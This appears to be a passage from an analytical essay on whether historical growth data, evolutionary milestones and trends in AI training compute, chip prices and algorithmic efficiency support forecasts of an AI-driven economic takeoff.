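The fairest test of a single accelerating process uses only data from before the Industrial Revolution, which leaves out the largest jump. Garfinkel ran such a test on world population up to 1700. His confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject exponential growth, for which B is zero.

This result counts against Kremer's simple model, in which B is 1, but it is weak evidence against hyperbolic growth in general. Population doubled about 7.2 times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and over that range the interval is consistent with anything from a roughly 60% fall in the growth rate to a twelvefold rise. Roodman objected that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is 1. Random errors in the population figures may also have lowered the estimate, for the reason Kremer gave.

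Christiano thinks such a regression is too sensitive to noise and prefers to compare growth over long spans. The world economy grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before 1 CE, but in Roodman's series it grew only 49-fold. Even very bad ancient data could hardly account for a gap that large, so growth must have been much slower before 1 CE.

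Christiano's argument is convincing within its limits, but the early period begins when nearly everyone was a forager, so slow growth before 5000 BCE fits Robin Hanson's hunting mode as well as it fits a hyperbola. Roodman's table shows when growth sped up.

| Period | Population growth a year | Output growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.005% |
| 5000 to 1000 BCE | 0.058% | 0.060% |
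| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.121% | 0.126% |
| 1 to 1000 CE | 0.046% | 0.043% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.100% | 0.165% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.160% | 0.185% |

Growth became more than ten times as fast around the time farming spread. For the next six thousand years it went up and down with no clear trend. Population grew by an average of 0.070% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% a year from 1 CE to 1500. Roodman's preferred parameters imply growth of about 0.16% a year at the output level of 1 CE, but actual growth averaged about a quarter of that for the next thousand years.

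So these figures support a jump at the start of farming better than steady acceleration during it. Growth seems to have picked up after 1000 CE, well before factories, which counts against a theory in which the growth rate stays the same from the start of farming until industry. But growth fluctuated enough that a few centuries of fast growth could be chance, and Christiano noted that his result depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE. If the true figure were higher, so that the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation would imply about hundredfold growth over the ten thousand years before 1 CE, which isn't far from the 49-fold growth in Roodman's series.

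### Productivity in England from 1250

Records from a single country can be much better than world totals. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population. Their method assumes, as Kremer's model does, that land is fixed, so wages fall as population grows. In logarithms:

wage = constant + productivity − α × labour

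The Black Death provides one estimate of α, which measures how strongly wages respond to population, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, and wages then rose. Once α is known, any change in wages not due to population must come from productivity.

By 1630 English wages and population had returned to almost their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, wages would have been higher for the same number of people. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

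"When Did Growth Begin?" fixes one break in English productivity growth at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimates the date of another between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but in the simplest version of the model there was about a one-in-four chance that the break came after 1680. This is good evidence that growth began before coal and factories transformed production, and reasonably good evidence that it began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with starting it.

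The size of the 1810 break depends heavily on how the model accounts for land. Steam engines burned coal, whereas people, draught animals and firewood all needed land to supply their energy, so land became much less important to production after 1760. If the model holds land's importance constant, productivity growth after 1810 is estimated at about 16% a decade instead of 5%, because the gradual decline in land's importance shows up as a larger jump in productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues could correct for this only because they had data on rents and capital.

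The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 isn't precise enough to prove that the period was a separate regime. Kremer's population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the range that Bouscasse and colleagues consider credible. The estimates are therefore compatible with both true stagnation and the slow early part of a hyperbola.

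The model also assumes a constant average growth rate between breaks, so gradual acceleration would show up as a step. Estimates from the simplest version suggest some acceleration, with growth of 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. England was also a small part of the world, so a sharp change there could coincide with a smooth change in the world total.

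### How good the figures are

Roodman takes his margins of error for population from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use. They are 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE gives no probability that the true figure lies within these margins. Roodman's series puts the population in 1 CE at 168 million, so a 75% margin gives a range of 42 million to 294 million. Even if the figure for 1000 CE were exactly right, average growth between the two dates could have been anywhere from slightly negative to 0.18% a year, more than twice Robin Hanson's farming rate.

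Roodman gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of the newest. He also found that B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 when he scaled the ancient figures down or up. That result is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but his check doesn't cover separate errors at different dates, which are more likely to create or hide a break.

Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers have often copied or adjusted one another's numbers, so ten similar estimates may rest on very little independent evidence. Filling the gaps between estimates can also make a series look more informative than it is, which is partly why Roodman avoided HYDE's own population figures.

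Conclusions about growth in the hunting era can depend heavily on one number. Robin Hanson's evidence for constant growth among hunters includes an estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC. Roodman traced it to a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss and found that the area and population density Weiss gave multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily accepted that there was probably a mistake. Hanson's earliest figure, for 2 million BC, comes from genetic evidence about how many people have living descendants, and that may be far fewer than the number alive at the time.

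Roodman uses older estimates by Edward Deevey, which he considers no worse. In Deevey's figures, population doubled about every 233,000 years between 1 million and 300,000 BCE, then about every 158,000 years until 25,000 BCE. Growth therefore accelerated within the hunting era, which contradicts Hanson's constant growth rate for that era. Both sets of estimates are largely guesswork, so hardly anything about growth within the era can be known with confidence.

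Output figures add uncertainty about incomes. Of the 24 figures for world output up to 1700 in Roodman's preferred series, only five use an income estimate for that date. He set income at subsistence level for 10,000 BCE and filled in the others by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption fails for the Black Death, after which incomes in Europe probably rose. In the series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

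DeLong used a different method, and his figures show income rising between 1 and 1000 CE, while Roodman's source shows a slight fall. When Roodman switched to DeLong's series, with both series ending in 2000, B fell only from 0.595 to 0.517. The choice of income series therefore has little effect on the pooled exponent, but it could easily change the apparent date of a break. For example, income accounts for about two-fifths of the output growth between 1000 and 1500 in the table above.

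Even the English evidence is open to dispute. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, but the economic historian Gregory Clark's series shows it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. An error in an earlier version of Clark's series also made productivity appear to fall by about 22% in a single decade, a drop that a researcher could easily mistake for a real break.

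Radiocarbon dates might let researchers avoid relying on the written estimates. Archaeologists can count dated remains from each period and use the count as a rough measure of population. Garfinkel collected such studies, which suggest that growth rose sharply in several regions when intensive farming began. But some archaeologists doubt the method, and older remains are less likely to survive, which can make a population seem to grow when it didn't. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for choosing between a smooth hyperbola and separate regimes.

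Christiano also noted that most of these regions already had some farming, and he saw no clear event marking the start of "intensive" farming. If researchers dated that start by when population began to rise, the match between the two would prove nothing. Garfinkel wasn't sure whether they had done so.

### What better data could settle

The most valuable new evidence would be a reliable population record for the farming era. If population followed a hyperbola with a B of 0.55, its growth rate would have risen many times over between the spread of farming and 1500, whereas if the farming era had its own exponential, the rate would have stayed about the same. Accurate figures for 5000 BCE, 1 CE and 1000 CE would help greatly to decide between the two, because random ups and downs matter less over thousands of years.

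Separate records for different regions would be better still, because farming began independently in several parts of the world. Each region could provide its own test of whether growth jumped when farming arrived, but archaeologists would have to date that arrival from seeds, tools or animal bones, not from population. Roodman considered a regional analysis but found the data too poor. His main source has only seven population estimates for the Americas before 1600, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that analysing it alone changes little.

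Long records of wages, population and rents from other countries would show whether productivity growth rose in steps or gradually during the change to industry, and whether it rose everywhere for similar reasons. But better data could not increase the number of changes in growth regime. On the standard account there have been only two, which is too few to estimate how often they happen or how much faster growth would be after the next one.

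## Takeoff arguments drawn from evolution and economic history

Several writers have used the two past changes of growth regime to forecast a third, and some have added older changes, such as the evolution of the human brain, to lengthen the record. They often predict a takeoff, a rapid rise in growth or capability caused by advanced AI. Each argument assumes that all the past accelerations had something in common and that the next one will share it.

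### Hanson's projection of the next mode

Robin Hanson uses his preferred model to forecast what growth mode might follow hunting, farming and industry. He measures how many times the doubling time halved at each change of mode, and how many times output doubled before the next mode began. He assumes that the values for the next change will come from the same distributions, so he treats each past value as a sample of what could happen next.

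World output shows only two speed-ups, so Hanson adds one from before humans. He treats the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, as the growth mode before hunting. In this model, industry doubles output every 6.3 years, so repeating each speed-up gives the following.

| Speed-up repeated | Halvings of the doubling time | Next doubling time |
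|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 7.3 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 7.9 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 7.2 | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson illustrates the slowest of these. If the new mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Fitting a hyperbola pools data from different years into one curve, whereas Hanson gives each era its own growth rate and pools the transitions between eras. His approach is a simple version of partial pooling, in which each era has its own parameters, all drawn from a common distribution.

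Using past transitions to predict the next one only works if the transitions are alike, and there is little reason to think they are. Hanson admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output. He suggests that larger economies may have more chances to discover a new growth mode, which would explain why transitions come after similar amounts of growth. But that wouldn't explain why each new mode should be about 150 times as fast as the last.

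Three similar numbers are weak evidence that the next will be similar, though Hanson calls the estimate "remarkably precise". If the number of halvings follows a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from three and a half days to seven weeks. Without the brain data, only two cases remain, and the same formula gives a range from an hour and a half to seven years, which is slightly longer than the industrial mode's doubling time.

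The estimate also depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never achieved. With Hanson's 2008 figure of 15 years, the same reasoning gives about three weeks or about three months. His other model, a sum of four exponentials, fits the past almost as well and gives four possible doubling times, from about 18 days to four years. He gave a range of one month to four years when he first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). The figure of one to two weeks therefore comes from his preference for one model, which the data hardly support over the other.

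The arrival dates are even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The brain growth data give 2072. When he counts only the doublings after industry becomes the largest part of the economy, which his model puts in 2020, the three dates move to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

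The forecast shifts by about eighty years depending on what Hanson counts, and the historical record doesn't show which count is right. He considers his growth-rate estimates more reliable than his dates, because a fit to data up to 1900 gives almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years. This agreement shows that the estimate is stable, but observed growth has not yet confirmed it.

### Kurzweil's milestones

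The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil looks much further back than Hanson. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he argues that every stage of evolution uses the methods of the previous stage to create the next. Evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and people now use that technology to produce better technology. He thinks this feedback is common to all eras and concludes that progress speeds up exponentially.

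Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, supports the argument with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The charts plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the period from one to ten years ago takes up as much space as the period from one billion to ten billion years ago. The milestones fall near a straight line, and the gaps between them get shorter towards the present. Kurzweil expects a singularity, a profound transformation of human capability, in 2045.

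Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended one of Kurzweil's charts, which stopped about thirty years before his book came out. The extended line implied that, by the month before the article, major inventions were arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that this one shows only that change accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, but if nobody can extend the chart, it can't support a date for the singularity. For forecasts he relies on charts with a linear time axis, such as those showing how quickly people adopted new communication technologies.

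Theodore Modis, the physicist who compiled the data for the milestone charts, complains in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil treated the data as far better evidence than they were. Modis had collected fourteen lists of milestones, but only Carl Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a complete list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list contained Modis's own guesses, and one came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists and counted it as a fifteenth source.

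*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) contains the 28 milestones that Modis distilled from these lists. The table shows some of them, each with the time until the next milestone on the full list.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next | Wait as a share of the time left to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million years | 57% |
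| First flowering plants | 130 million | 75 million years | 58% |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 years | 66% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 years | 43% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 years | 50% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 316 years | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 years | 55% |

In 26 of the 27 waits on the full list, the share is between a third and three-quarters, so each milestone is roughly half as far from 2000 as the one before. A list with that property seems to converge on the date its author is looking back from. The pattern could come from real acceleration or from how people remember the past.

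In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a similar pattern in human history: the intervals between notable events over the last 40,000 years shrink as if they would reach zero within a few decades. He then asks whether human memory produced the pattern. *2006* (2007) suggests that if people give equal space in memory and history books to the last century, the several centuries before it and the several thousand years before those, important events will always seem to be speeding up.

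Comparing lists written at different dates could help separate the two explanations. If the acceleration is real, old and new lists should converge on about the same date, but if memory causes it, each should converge on its author's own time. David Roodman's review of earlier work includes a list François Meyer published in 1947, which puts upswings in human development at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about two-fifths as long as the one before. If that continued, the next upswing would come around 2014 and the series would converge around 2190. That is long after Meyer's own time, which counts slightly against the memory explanation, but he was looking for acceleration when he chose the dates.

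Modis thinks change will slow down instead. He assumes all his milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the wait for the next. A shorter wait therefore means more added complexity. An exponential fitted to these complexity values predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis saw none. An S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, had pointed out that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century.

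That is good evidence against extending the exponential, but the S-curve was not much more accurate. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential did. He now expects the next milestone around 2050.

The results depend heavily on what counts as one milestone. Modis groups nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA together, and someone once told him that he should have included Facebook. A forecaster could similarly treat AI as one milestone or several. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports physicist Jonathan Huebner's finding that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

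Modis admits that forgetting could explain the whole exponential pattern, but thinks people would remember the few most important events. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten. But if so, milestones from the billions of years before the Renaissance contribute almost nothing to the forecasts, which are based on about six events.

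Modis argues more generally that exponential growth always turns into an S-curve eventually. This is probably true, but it leaves the timing open. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since 1900 and got a ceiling of about nine billion. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. The ceiling of an S-curve can therefore depend on the choice of period as much as the explosion date of a hyperbola does.

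### Evolution as evidence about intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, uses evolution to ask how much capability better brains produced, rather than to look for a pattern in the dates of past accelerations. He also asks what would happen if an intelligent system could improve its own design. He debated takeoff with Hanson in 2008 and developed his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

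Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two species separated only several million years ago. Yet only humans developed farming, science and spacecraft. Brains also use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring larger ones if the benefits had run out quickly. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in intelligence kept bringing benefits over this range, with no sign of steeply diminishing returns.

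Yudkowsky then argues that an AI that could do AI research would improve the process that produced it, whereas natural selection stayed about as slow and blind at designing brains even as hominids got smarter. He therefore expects AI to improve much faster than brains did, possibly so fast that one project gets far ahead of everyone else. He also objects to forecasting AI from Hanson's growth modes, because a new causal structure can produce a curve unlike any earlier one.

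Hanson objects that the comparison with chimpanzees gives too much credit to individual brains. He thinks humans pulled ahead largely because they could copy one another and so accumulate culture. His growth series fits this view, since early humans with large brains still took over two hundred thousand years to double their output. He also argues that people have long used tools to make better tools, and this feedback has not normally let one inventor or firm outgrow everyone else. Because useful knowledge is spread over many people and firms that trade with and copy one another, he expects AI to speed up the whole economy rather than a single project. He prefers to forecast with economic ideas that researchers have tested on many cases rather than new ones devised for AI.

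The Tasmanians' loss of bone tools supports part of Hanson's objection, since they had the same kind of brain as other humans. But culture can't be the whole explanation either, because chimpanzees have never built up a culture like ours, no matter how many of them there were. Brains and culture developed together in one lineage, so we can't tell from the fossil record how much each contributed.

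Yudkowsky's argument is closer than Kurzweil's to the third position on growth curves, because it applies a causal relation from one era to another and explains what else changes. But it assumes that returns to better brains are evidence about returns to better software. Even if they are, a high return in one lineage doesn't show how fast an AI project could improve itself, or whether its competitors could keep up.

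### Whether the choice of model changes the forecast

The choice between one hyperbola and a series of exponentials matters less in the long run than it seems. Roodman points out that if Hanson's reasoning applied to one revolution after another, the result would also be a singularity. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last. The next mode would then last about 17 weeks, and the infinitely many modes after it would all fit into the following day, so on a large scale the curve would be a hyperbola with steps in it.

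Hanson thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, so he doesn't expect an infinite series of growth modes. Even a slow new mode that doubled output every two years would double it twenty times in forty years. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, so both models predict enormous growth but don't describe what follows.

The models differ more about the next few decades. Under a hyperbola, growth should already be accelerating, so several decades without acceleration are evidence against it. If growth comes in separate modes, steady growth is normal until a new mode appears, so it is little evidence about whether one is coming. A hyperbola therefore implies earlier warning and a more definite date, such as Roodman's median of 2047, while Hanson's model allows a long period of steady growth followed by a sudden change.

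Paul Christiano, who favours the view that growth will accelerate continuously, describes how a new growth mode could still give some warning. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years, it might add five percentage points to annual growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy, and ten points one or two years later. People who watched only total output would have a few years' notice, and those who watched the automated sector would have more.

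A forecast changes much more if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event. The existence of separate growth regimes doesn't imply that another, faster one must follow. Hanson predicts one by assuming that past transitions belong to a continuing series, and his data can't test that assumption.

Christiano doesn't think the choice of model should change the forecast much. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he says that history supports only "maybe, maybe not" about a takeoff soon. He treats acceleration as irregular, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output brings some chance of it. He thinks the recent slowdown makes stagnation more likely, but he still expects growth to accelerate eventually.

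A rough calculation shows how much the chance of another transition depends on measuring time in doublings of output rather than years. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled about 26 times over two million years, with two transitions, or one for every thirteen doublings. At recent growth rates, output would double about three times by 2100, which gives about a one-in-five chance of another transition. If a transition were equally likely in every year instead, the chance by 2100 would be about one in 14,000. Christiano's approach therefore also assumes that a doubling of output brings a similar chance of change in every era, whether it takes 200,000 years or 20.

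This assumption is plausible if larger economies produce more new ideas, but two transitions can't confirm it. Christiano uses the historical record mainly to argue against assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. He looks at what is happening in technology to judge whether a takeoff is near.

Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the post, is more sceptical of the historical data. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concludes that we are in "a state of significant ignorance" about growth before industry, and that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He therefore sees less reason in history to expect explosive growth than Roodman does.

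However, Tom Davidson reasonably argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that if we don't know why growth sped up in the past, or why it has been steady since about 1900, we can't rule out another acceleration. Poor data on ancient growth are a reason to distrust a date like 2047 or a doubling time of two weeks, but they don't show that the chance of a takeoff is small.

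## Trends in computing power across changes of technology

AI forecasts rely heavily on trends in computing, which has far better records than ancient economies. But in computing too, a series can keep the same name while the causes of its growth change. Three examples are the price of computation, the amount of computing developers use to train AI models, and the efficiency of their training methods.

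### The price of computation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 well-known calculators and computers. The machines span the twentieth century and five technologies: mechanical parts, relays, valves, transistors and chips. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966 and every year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that a single accelerating process ran through all five technologies, and that a new technology took over whenever the old one neared its limits.

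Two kinds of feedback could justify fitting a single curve. Engineers use existing computers to design better ones, and cheaper computing attracts more customers, whose money pays for further research. Neither depends on a particular technology, because customers don't much care whether valves or chips perform their calculations.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found a sharp break instead. He gathered figures for 253 devices and estimated what a standard amount of computation cost on each. The price fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. The best-fitting break was in 1944, although he couldn't rule out neighbouring years. His estimates for each period imply these halving times for the price.

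| Period | Time for the price of computation to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear fall |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Kurzweil's first period, 1910 to 1950, includes decades of slow progress and a few years of very fast progress. Nordhaus's rates imply an average halving time of about eleven years over that period, but Kurzweil gives three. So they disagree about how much progress there was and when it happened, perhaps because Kurzweil chose famous machines that were ahead of their time. Nordhaus retells a story that supports the slower figure. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five.

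The break could be an illusion, since Nordhaus also had to change how he measured performance in the 1940s. Before then he used the time a machine took to add numbers, and afterwards he used broader formulas and benchmark tests. To check whether the two kinds of measure were consistent, a colleague had a modern personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper by this direct test, and 410 billion times by the combined index. Estimates for the earliest machines can differ threefold, but an error of that size would change the annual growth rate over sixty years by only about two percentage points.

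The early record also suggests that demand alone wasn't enough to lower the cost of computation. Manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, yet computation hardly got cheaper. Design feedback was probably weak as well, because an adding machine is little help in designing a better one. Programmable computers are much more useful for designing better computers, which is a reason to pool the data after 1945 but not to include the earlier machines.

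Even after 1945, changes in technology and changes in pace don't match well. Transistors replaced valves without speeding up the fall in prices, and the acceleration around 1985 came fourteen years after the first microprocessor. A new technology therefore does not necessarily start a new growth regime. Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the doubling time for AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 1.7 years, which is slower than Kurzweil's rate for 2001. The comparison is rough because AI chips aren't whole computers and their progress has come in spurts, but it counts against the idea that progress always accelerates.

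### Training compute from 1952 to 2026

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) reported that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed some of this growth to better chips but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A later addendum extended the record back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012.

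Even the steep growth after 2012 happened in several stages. Most researchers used between one and eight chips until 2014, then between ten and a hundred. After 2016, new methods let them spread the work over many more chips. Each stage removed a limit on the previous one, but nothing guaranteed that researchers would remove the next one as quickly.

Compute did not keep growing at OpenAI's rate. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) report in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 300-fold in the two and a half years between them.

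OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 and sorted them into three eras.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Largest models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

Starting the second era in 2012 instead of 2010 gives almost the same doubling time. The third trend is less certain because Sevilla and colleagues picked out the largest models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds give doubling times between 10 and 12 months, so the growth rate is fairly stable, but the researchers acknowledge that the largest models may not be a separate category.

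If the large-budget models follow a separate trend, that would explain OpenAI's result. Over nearly the same years, the computing power used to train models in Sevilla and colleagues' data, taken together, doubled every 3.7 months. From late 2015, companies with far bigger budgets began to train models such as AlphaGo, so a line fitted to both groups rose partly because its later points came from richer developers. A single trend that slowed after 2017 would also fit, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends, mainly because the single trend failed to predict later models.

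In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with about three times as much data. For notable models since 2010, compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and neither a curve with a sudden change nor a hyperbola clearly fitted better than a single exponential. But growth among the very largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. That figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3-fold a year, so two game-playing systems can change the forecast considerably.

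Growth in language models' compute also slowed. It was 9.5-fold a year after 2017, but for the largest models it fell to about fivefold a year around 2020, when they caught up with the biggest models in other fields. Any forecast that extended the faster rate would have assumed that they could keep catching up after the gap had closed.

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rate could have predicted later models. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives about half of its compute estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and four-fifths of its estimate for Gemini Ultra, released later that year. This is a good match, but Epoch AI had already seen those models when it chose the rate. With data only up to GPT-3, it would have considered anything from threefold to sevenfold annual growth, and by the release of GPT-4 the highest of those rates gives about ten times as much compute as the lowest.

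Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the computing power used for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. But Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' closed models since early 2025, so the estimate is less reliable for the last two years than for the period before.

### Spending, chips and time

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips has grown 1.7-fold a year, their speed 1.4-fold and the length of runs 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the growing number of chips accounts for about 40% of the total growth.

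For a forecast, it helps to replace the number of chips with their cost:

training compute = value of the chips × performance per dollar × length of the run

Each of these three drivers has its own limit, and the limit on run length is the clearest. A developer who starts a very long run commits to today's chips and methods, while a rival who waits can use better ones and finish first. Epoch AI calculates that this makes runs longer than about nine months not worthwhile. At the current pace, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

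Suppose a developer starts with $2 billion of chips and a three-month training run, and wants compute to grow fivefold every year. Performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, and runs get 1.4 times as long each year until they reach nine months. Both rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows how much the developer's chips must be worth.

| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Performance per dollar (start = 1) | Length of run | Value of chips |
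|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 months | $2 billion |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.2 months | $4.8 billion |
| 2 | 25 | 2.3 | 5.9 months | $11 billion |
| 3 | 125 | 3.4 | 8.2 months | $27 billion |
| 4 | 625 | 5.1 | 9 months | $82 billion |
| 5 | 3,125 | 7.6 | 9 months | $274 billion |
| 6 | 15,625 | 11.4 | 9 months | $915 billion |

Compute would grow exponentially at a constant rate, but the value of the chips would have to grow 2.4-fold a year at first and 3.3-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. By the sixth year, a single run would need chips worth almost as much as the whole world's capital spending on AI in 2026, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the developer could raise the value of its chips by only 70% a year after runs reached their maximum length, compute growth would drop to about 2.5-fold a year. No one could have predicted this slowdown from the first four years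 of compute data alone.

Real spending has followed a similar path. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold a year, a figure that includes the effect of run length, since longer runs cost more. Combined with gains in chip performance per dollar, this roughly reproduces the fivefold growth in compute, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. OpenAI warned in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the trend, but the largest runs then used hardware worth only a few million dollars, so spending could still rise a great deal.

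### Whether training methods improve at a yearly rate

Better methods let developers train an equally good model with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that such improvements had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the efficiency gain at twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which starts from models' capability scores, puts it at about sixfold a year, or ninefold for the models with the best methods, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. The range is wide partly because compute and methods improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made models better.

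In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, including the switch to transformers from an older kind of network called an LSTM, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

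The switch to transformers mattered much more at larger scales. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute levels of 2023 implies that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. In 2022 developers, who had been following a rule that favoured larger models, learned to increase training data as fast as model size, which gave a further factor of 3.7. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted contributed a factor of only 2.6, and the gains multiply to about 3,360.

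The switch to transformers can look like steady progress for a simple reason. Suppose the error of the old method falls with compute, C, as C^(−α), while the error of the new one falls faster, as C^(−β). The old method then needs f times as much compute to match the new one, where:

f = k × C^(1−α/β)

with k a constant. The advantage grows with compute even if nobody invents anything further. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year and calculate that the efficiency of a modern transformer relative to an LSTM then rises by 63% a year. That implies a power of about 0.35 in the formula. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same invention would yield about 37% a year, and if compute stopped growing, the gain would stop too.

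The choice of baseline also changes the rate. Modern transformers often use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. These models are about twice as efficient as a standard transformer at any size, so their yearly improvement over that baseline is zero. Compared with an LSTM, they improve by 63% a year. A forecaster therefore cannot take the yearly rate from one comparison and apply it to another.

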